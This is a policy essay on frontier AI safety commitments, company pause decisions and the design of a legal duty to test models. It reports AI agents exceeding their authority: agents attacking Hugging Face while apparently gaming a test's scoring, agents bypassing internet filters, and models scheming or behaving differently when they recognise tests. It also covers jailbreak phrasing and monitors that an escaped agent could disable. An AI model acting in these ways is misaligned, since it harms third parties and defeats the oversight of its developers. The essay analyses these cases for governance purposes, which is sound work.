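For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies' policies and conduct on 37 indicators, using public material and a voluntary company survey. In the newest edition, from July 2026, Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. The best grade on "existential safety", which concerns whether people could keep control of much more capable AI, was a D+.

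The grades measure companies against what the experts think they should do, which may be quite different from what they promised. DeepSeek got an F, but it never signed the Seoul commitments, so it can't have broken them. The institute also campaigns in this debate and called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. Some of its reviewers run advocacy groups. The grades are therefore informed opinions from people who mostly want stricter standards. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the grades also don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

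The table puts the three sets of results side by side for the larger American developers.

| Company | White House promises with public evidence, end of 2024 | Quality of written framework, 2025 | Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
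| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Google's scores of 77% and 20% don't conflict, because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether the company had done something under each heading, while Stelling and colleagues compared its safety framework with the standards of much older industries. Meta's framework rates slightly higher than Google's because it describes specific threats in more detail and relies less on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Ratings that also count safety research and model cards put Google well ahead of Meta, so a company's safety work can evidently be better than its written commitments.

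### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's revised policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped its promise to pause if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If restraint is a collective action problem, as Anthropic argued, a company that pauses alone does little to make the world safer, and may make it more dangerous if less careful rivals take the lead.

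Under its new policy, Anthropic's promise to pause applies mainly when it could pause without losing its lead. Suppose its new model needs three months of extra safety work. If Anthropic is a year ahead of its nearest rival, it can pause and still be nine months ahead. If it is only a month ahead, it would lose its lead by pausing, and the policy doesn't require it to pause. If the rival had the same policy, it wouldn't have to pause either, and both companies would carry on with models they considered inadequately protected.

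The change has some merit. If Anthropic would have abandoned the old promise under pressure anyway, the public is better off knowing in advance. The new policy also requires the company to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders can check whether a report appears, but they had no way to verify in advance how Anthropic would behave in a crisis.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies cited what their competitors were doing. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

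Stelling and colleagues identify a related problem in frameworks that measure a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer. Company A might release a model that is slightly more dangerous than anything on the market, on the grounds that the difference is small. Company B can then use A's model as its baseline and release a slightly more dangerous one, and A can do the same in turn. Both companies follow their policies throughout, but the total increase in risk has no limit.

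A study of whether companies obey their policies would miss cases where a company rewrites a policy before acting, because the company never breaks it. Comparing successive versions would reveal the change. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification. They note that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes.

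### When companies did stop

The best evidence that companies have kept their voluntary commitments comes from August and September 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model gets a score for each attempt. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

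The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

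Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI held the model back because of a test result, a step the 2023 commitments did not require. By 19 November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #195* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

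Companies at least sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned product while its competitors kept releasing models, though no statute required it to. None of this would have happened if a simple version of the race argument were right.

But an agent that attacks other people's computers is a bad product as well as a hazard, so the company's interests and the public's largely coincide in these cases. The pauses are weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that works well for its customers but also gives a stranger useful help with a pathogen.

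OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves what to stop, when to stop and when to start again. OpenAI said in September that it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Outsiders had no obvious way to tell how demanding that standard was.

### Letting evaluators inside

Outside evaluators who work within the company could help with that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and internal testing, when the incidents of 2026 took place. A tester who receives the finished model shortly before release would have started work after all of them had happened.

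OpenAI acted on the pledge within about two months. In November, Mowshowitz described its arrangement as "somewhat embedded evaluators", and a little later he wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of them. Amodei has since published a second essay setting out five things he wants from AI legislation and the steps Anthropic has already taken towards them on its own.

The hedges in Mowshowitz's descriptions matter because calling evaluators "embedded" reveals little about their access or independence. An evaluator who works on site but cannot see training logs may learn less than an outsider with good access. It also matters whether evaluators can publish findings that the company dislikes, and whether the company can end the arrangement when they do. Neither company would break a law by removing its evaluators. The draft SAFE AI Act would change that by placing government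 evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public use, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

### The White House accord

The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is one page long, and Trump described its approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

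The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- They will monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls from outside.
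- An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord improves on the 2023 and 2024 texts in some ways. It names alignment, which neither of them did, and it covers all of training, so a company can't comply by testing only the finished product. It also says that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

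In other ways the accord is weaker. Its four layers include a general duty to fix problems, but no promise like Seoul's to withhold a model that is too risky. They call for monitoring alignment but include no commitment to fund research on it. The accord sets no common testing method or auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The reports go to the company's own board.

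The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on some deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls into practice. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

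At the time of the meeting, none of these deadlines had passed, so nobody could yet tell whether the signatories had kept their commitments. It will be easy to confirm whether they have hired an auditor, but harder to judge the minimum standards, since each company sets its own and the accord doesn't say how strict they must be. Still, the 2023 commitments had no official follow-up of this kind. Wang and colleagues call the lack of any mechanism to monitor them a key design flaw.

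### Would a law have done better?

Companies' record on voluntary commitments can't directly show what a law would add, because there is no comparison group. Researchers would need to compare similar companies over the same period, some bound by a law and some not. Wang and colleagues say that voluntary and mandatory AI policies are both too recent for there to be much evidence on which works better.

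Six companies promised a safety framework and never published one. They probably would have if there had been a penalty, since complying was easy and the breach was obvious. With a penalty, companies would probably also have disclosed more evidence about the security of their model weights, at least in confidence to a regulator. In both cases the duty is clear, and the companies only lack a strong enough reason to fulfill it.

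A penalty would do much less to enforce a promise to "advance AI safety research". Two of the researchers read the same documents with the same criteria and still disagreed about a quarter of the scores, partly because the wording was ambiguous, and a court would have the same trouble. Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments be precise, suit the company they apply to and allow the public to verify them. These qualities are at least as important in a statute, because a vague law, unlike a vague pledge, exposes companies to fines they can't predict.

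Making companies' written policies legally enforceable could weaken them. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "we will pause if the model passes this test" takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we may consider pausing". xAI's removal of its thresholds shows how easily a company can weaken its framework, though nothing shows that it did so for legal reasons. A law that punishes broken promises therefore also needs to set out what companies must promise, or it will give them a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

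Passing a law may not be enough to raise standards quickly, though the evidence from Europe is weak. Mistral got the lowest score in the Safety Index although it is based in the European Union, whose AI Act already places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But the index doesn't measure compliance with the Act, and companies that sign the Act's code of practice give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the reviewers may not have seen everything Mistral has written.

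Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to the pauses of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reacted within weeks to a kind of incident that lawmakers in 2023 would hardly have foreseen. Advocates of binding rules can reply that the companies acted only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that a legal duty to control models during internal testing might have prevented the break-ins. The incidents alone can't settle either claim, because both depend on what would have happened under a different law.

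California's law should provide better evidence. Researchers could score the same companies on the same indicators before and after it took effect, and compare the developers it covers with those it does not. Such a study would be imperfect, because the break-in at Hugging Face gave every company another reason to improve its safety work in 2026.

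## What would a duty to evaluate before release contain?

If a law only punishes companies for breaking their own policies, the companies decide what the duty requires. A legislature that wanted to decide this itself would have to choose which models to cover, what to test for, how thoroughly to test, and what should happen when a model does badly. It could borrow a good deal from the companies' existing safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven developers committed to testing in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do.

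A company without that commitment can keep its other promises by testing lightly, because a model crosses a threshold only if testing reveals a dangerous ability. METR also counted only whether each policy covers a subject, so its totals don't distinguish firm commitments from vague ones.

A few words can decide whether a part of the duty is strict or nearly empty, as these invented wordings show.

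| Part of the duty | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Our most advanced models" | Any model above 10^26 training operations, or any that matches one on set tests |
| Dangers | "Relevant risks" | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, every time |
| Elicitation | "Reasonable testing" | Safeguards off, current tools, a minimum number of attempts |
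| Threshold | "Severe risk" | A result that the company fixes before testing starts |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" | Outside experts try to defeat the version that customers will get |
| Outside access | "Where appropriate" | At least 30 days with the final model and its training records |
| Publication | "A summary of our findings" | Results, test conditions, failures, and a note of anything withheld |
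| Decision | "Taking the results into account" | No release above the threshold unless every named reviewer agrees |
| Retesting | "Major new versions" | After any change that raises scores by a set amount, and every six months |

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference the wording makes. A developer has just finished training a model called Kestrel and hopes to release it in two months.

### Which models, and which dangers?

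Kestrel took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so a law with a threshold of 10^26 covers it. Its developer then trains a smaller model on Kestrel's answers, using a twentieth of the computation, and the smaller model performs almost as well. A law that counts only the smaller model's own training operations doesn't cover it. The strong wording does, because of the model's test results, but somebody first has to run a short screening test to find out whether the duty applies.

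OpenAI's leaders have suggested setting limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. The number of operations used in training is a cruder measure of danger but easier to count.

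METR found that the dangers the frameworks covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Automated research is a danger because a model that can do an AI researcher's job could speed up AI development until people can no longer check each new system before the next one arrives. Fewer frameworks cover loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it.

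The American government's plans are narrower. The voluntary tests that the Trump administration finalized in August measure hacking ability (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The reviews in Josh Gottheimer's bill would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk. Neither covers loss of control or automated AI research, so a model could pass both and still habitually exceed its instructions.

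A list of dangers also needs a minimum severity, or it will cover harms as minor as a spam email written with a model's help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### How hard do the testers have to try?

When testers ask Kestrel to attack a practice network, it refuses. If they stop there, they have learned something about its refusals and nothing about its ability. A thief who steals the model can strip out the refusals, and a persistent user may find a way round them. For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

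The number of attempts also affects what a test finds. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in two of ten attempts. If the model's true success rate is one in five, a tester who tries once has an 80% chance of missing the ability, while one who tries ten times has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Either tester's report would satisfy a law that only required companies to "test for cyber capabilities."

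Suppose Kestrel solves 30% of a set of expert-level hacking tasks in a quick test, and 62% once testers remove its safeguards, give it current tools and allow more attempts. For comparison, when UK AISI tested models on the expert-level tasks in its own suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 48.6%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%.

Testers can always try harder, so the duty also needs a stopping point. One option is to require testers to match the effort that a well-funded criminal group could make. Judging that level of effort would still be subjective, but an auditor could at least check whether the testers had spent two days or two months.

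### Thresholds and safeguards

Kestrel's developer set its threshold at 50% before testing began. The model's score of 62% exceeds that threshold, whereas 30% would have been well below it. The developer chose the threshold in advance because a team that already knows the score and has a launch date can easily find reasons to accept 62%.

Most real thresholds are descriptions rather than scores. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. OpenAI's 2021 baseline stays fixed as rival models improve, but Meta's wording leaves room to argue that a new model does not "uniquely" enable a threat if a competitor's model already enables it. That argument would allow the steady increase in risk that Stelling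 and colleagues warned about.

Where the threshold is set can matter more than how good the test is. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model made large gains on easy, medium and hard hacking challenges but solved none in the hardest group. OpenAI treated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. If OpenAI had set the threshold at solving one of Irregular's hardest challenges, Astra would have fallen below it with the same results.

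A developer whose model crosses a threshold can usually still release it, but must show that its safeguards work. Kestrel's developer adds a filter, which blocks 99% of 1,000 known hacking requests. This result is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do, because an attacker who fails with a known request will try a new one. The developer's written standard is that outside experts should find no reliable way past the filter in 80 hours. They find one in 30, so the developer repairs the filter and postpones the release by three weeks. The experts then try for another 80 hours and find no reliable way past it.

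Requests with both harmless and harmful uses are harder to handle. Scale AI, working with CAISI, wrote 600 such chemistry questions and tested about 30 frontier models on them. When a model recognised that a question had a potentially harmful use, it still answered in most cases, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A stricter filter would also block questions from working chemists, so a law that rewarded only blocking would push developers towards less useful models.

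### What can outsiders see and publish?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing before and after release, including in classified settings. UK AISI also tests models before release. Britain has no frontier AI law, so UK AISI depends on companies' consent, as CAISI does.

A right of access is of little use without the staff to exercise it. CAISI receives $10 million a year and has no permanent director, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Gottheimer's bill would give the job to the National Security Agency, which would also receive information about each model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

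Those records can matter as much as the model. An outside evaluator can confirm the 62% with only the finished Kestrel, but having the training data also lets them check whether the test tasks were in it, which would make the score meaningless.

OpenAI signed contracts on 16 November that give four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) unusually deep access. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different stages of training, and question the staff who did the work. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that they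 have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

Apollo's terms are also a useful model for a rule on publication. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The main restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

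The government has been less open. A White House official would not immediately tell Reuters what the administration's cyber tests would measure or how it would report the results. CAISI had stopped publishing its regular assessments by August.

Nobody should publish the method that got past Kestrel's first filter, but the developer can disclose that such a method existed, that experts found it in 30 hours, and that a later attempt failed. The developer should also record any changes it makes to its report. OpenAI released Astra's safety report on 3 September and expanded its account of the limitations six days later, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One addition was the caveat that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, which might have mattered to people deciding whether to use the model in the first week.

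### Who decides, and when does the duty start again?

Kestrel's repaired filter has met the developer's standard, and the launch team wants to go ahead. Under the weak wording, the chief executive reads a summary and approves the release. Under the strong wording, three named reviewers must all agree, and one refuses because 80 hours is short compared with the time a criminal group could spend. They compromise by giving vetted security firms the full model and everyone else a version that refuses advanced hacking tasks. The developer publishes its reasons along with the results.

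OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's safety decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because it says "may" rather than "must", outsiders can't tell from it whether a particular decision will be reviewed. Gottheimer's bill would largely remove the company's discretion.

Three months later, Kestrel's developer gives it software that lets it work on a task for a day instead of an hour. The model hasn't changed, but it can now finish attacks that it used to abandon. A duty that applies only to new models would not cover this change. Gottheimer's bill would require another review after "substantial modifications", which leaves open whether new software counts. OpenAI reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months under EU rules. It must revise them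 if further training or new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

A full retest after every small update would be impractical for companies that change their products constantly. A less demanding rule would require a short screening test after each update, and a full retest only if the score rises by, say, five percentage points.

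### Why many advocates call "before release" too late

Everything so far assumes that the danger starts when customers get the model. The Hugging Face incident showed that it can start earlier.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

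A law requiring tests before release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the kind of test such a law would require. Stricter rules on elicitation could even make a similar incident more likely. When testers remove a model's safeguards, give it better tools and let it try repeatedly, they also put it in a position to do the most damage if it gets out.

Outside testers have the same problem. An agent went beyond its permitted task during one of UK AISI's evaluations, and the institute had to work with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agent left there. UK AISI is now restricting internet access during cyber tests and adding real-time monitoring, SecurityBrief UK reported. In September, UK AISI published results from a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than earlier OpenAI models. With some of OpenAI's safeguards switched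 off, it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

A duty to test has to include a duty to contain the test. CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for this on 16 October. Under these practices, operators should limit what agents can reach, have outsiders assess their controls, and start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They should also report near misses to the government. All ten practices are voluntary, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains.

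### Checks before internal use

The developer's engineers might have been using Kestrel for weeks, giving it access to the company's code and computers, before testers measured its hacking ability. A rule that only requires testing before release would come too late to cover this internal use. It could also miss automated AI research, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

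OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that none of the company's existing tests had caught. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The company had told the model to share certain results only on an internal messaging system, but the model got past the restrictions on its network access and posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use.

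Supporters of earlier checks can cite this as proof that internal use affects outsiders. OpenAI concluded instead that limited, monitored use finds problems that tests miss. Both are right, and together they suggest a rule that lets internal use expand in stages. A developer might need a basic check before 20 employees try a model that has no internet access, and a much fuller one before thousands use it with tools.

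Company policy is already moving this way, though unevenly. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and it covers released models but internal ones only "in some cases". By November, OpenAI said a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. It also monitors all internal use that involves tools. A statute could make that practice a duty for every frontier developer, and the draft SAFE AI Act would go further by bringing in government evaluators.

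### Safety cases before training

The second extension would apply before or during training, when there may be no finished model to test. At that stage, advocates propose safety cases, the structured arguments that Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to present. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying models.

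On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and that these should ideally amount to safety cases (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team explains how it will discourage misaligned behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
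2. Another colleague writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument, and the team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
5. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes what it found.

The dissent may be the most valuable step. Suppose the safety case for Kestrel's successor gives an estimate of 1 run in 100 for agents escaping containment, and 1 escape in 20 for the monitors missing it. If the two failures are independent, an escape will go unnoticed in 1 run out of 2,000. The dissenter then notices that the monitors run on the same network as the agents, so an escaped agent could switch them off. The true figure could then be close to 1 in 100, or 20 times worse. Testing the containment and the monitors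 separately would not have revealed this.

A safety case is only as good as its evidence. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz supported the proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but doubted that following all of it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about any method that works through a list of risks, because the list may omit the risk that matters.

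The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A company could follow them fully and still release a model without adequate tests, so they would add to a duty to evaluate before release but could not replace it.

### Does this reach into research itself?

The case against rules on training and internal use is stronger than the case against requiring tests of finished products, because such rules would regulate research. Many training runs are experiments that never become products. A regulator who had to approve them would be judging scientific work before anyone knew what it would show. The regulator would also have little evidence to judge by, because a safety case depends partly on how the model behaves, and the model wouldn't exist yet. Delays would hold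 up alignment researchers, who need capable models to study. Companies would also have to disclose their plans for their next large runs, which are among their most valuable secrets.

Developers might respond by splitting one large run into several smaller ones below the legal threshold, which would make the research harder to oversee without making it safer.

Developers can partly address the problem of missing evidence by making a first safety case from smaller models and updating it as training proceeds. OpenAI trained and tested models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved before going ahead with the large run it had delayed in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This approach works less well if new abilities appear suddenly at larger scale, which is also when a safety case would be most useful.

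Governments already regulate research when an experiment can hurt people outside the laboratory. Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens have to follow containment rules even if they never sell anything. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who makes a similar point bluntly about AI. Heelan thinks companies should train models only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is theirs to solve.

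David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned over a related disagreement. He argued that learning from mistakes after deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The comparison supports adding more layers of protection, but nuclear engineers have decades of experience with similar reactors, while each frontier model is partly new.

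The research objection is strong against a rule that makes outsiders approve every large experiment in advance. It is much weaker against a duty to contain agents, write a safety case for the few largest runs and let an auditor read it, because the company could still choose what to study. In the case of Kestrel's successor, the researchers could run the same experiment after moving the monitors to a separate network.

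OpenAI's newest proposal would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. InfoCom reported that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would play. Until someone settles those questions, every reviewer who can veto a training run will work for the company conducting it.

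## How much can evaluations show?

Critics call a legal duty to test models premature because a law can't ensure that the tests are informative. They argue that if no existing test can establish that a model is safe, companies would spend months on tests that prove little, and the public might mistake a pass for a guarantee of safety.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raised a version of this objection to OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law that would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory before release. Khan found that the proposal's main duties depend on methods nobody has developed yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, help with cyberattacks and weapons, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

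Most specialists would accept much of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that current methods don't reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment, and that reliable testing has become harder since early 2025. It also describes an "evaluation gap" between how models do in tests and how they behave in use. In one study it cites, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

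### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and testers do *n* independent runs. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible. This rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

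| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this still allows, at 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

It may be practical to test a model on three million short questions, because a computer can send them and score the answers. Three million hour-long agent runs would take more than 340 years if done one after another, though a company could do many at once. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling, which leaves a bound of 3 in 100,000.

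Even that bound holds only if the runs are independent, and they often aren't, because test writers produce many prompts from one template. If 300 prompts consist of 12 groups of 25 similar ones, and results within a group have a modest correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The testers then have the equivalent of about 88 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. The bound also holds only if the testers notice every failure. If an automatic grader misses half of them, the bound doubles.

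The hardest assumption to defend is that test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive in use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of those users weren't attacking the model, so the result doesn't show that the tests are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the tests with.

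Attackers also search deliberately for prompts that work. If one phrasing in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards, testers who try 300 will find none about three times in four. An attacker whose script tries 5,000 will almost certainly find one and can then reuse it. The phrasing may be simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough.

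Testing is still useful for common failures. If a model misbehaves once in 100 runs, 299 independent runs have a 95% chance of catching it, and most of the public test suites that Kaur examined are at least that large. The objection is strongest for rare catastrophes, which frontier safety laws are mainly meant to prevent.

### Models that recognise tests

More test runs don't help if a model behaves differently in tests than after release. Three million runs without a failure would put a limit on how often it fails in testing, but not on how often it fails once released.

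Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on scheming, in which a model covertly acts against its instructions. Training against covert behaviour reduced it but made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about tests and fell when they introduced such reasoning. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

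Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model counts as safe if it schemes in at most 10% of cases, and testers observe 5%. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, well over the limit. A model that schemes 5% of the time both in testing and in use would get the same score, and averaging more runs would not distinguish the two.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. The team, which included two UK AISI researchers,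 treats these scores as an upper bound on how well models spot tests unprompted, since a model may not consider the question unless somebody asks. But a model could hide its ability by answering dishonestly, and nobody has yet ruled that out.

In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

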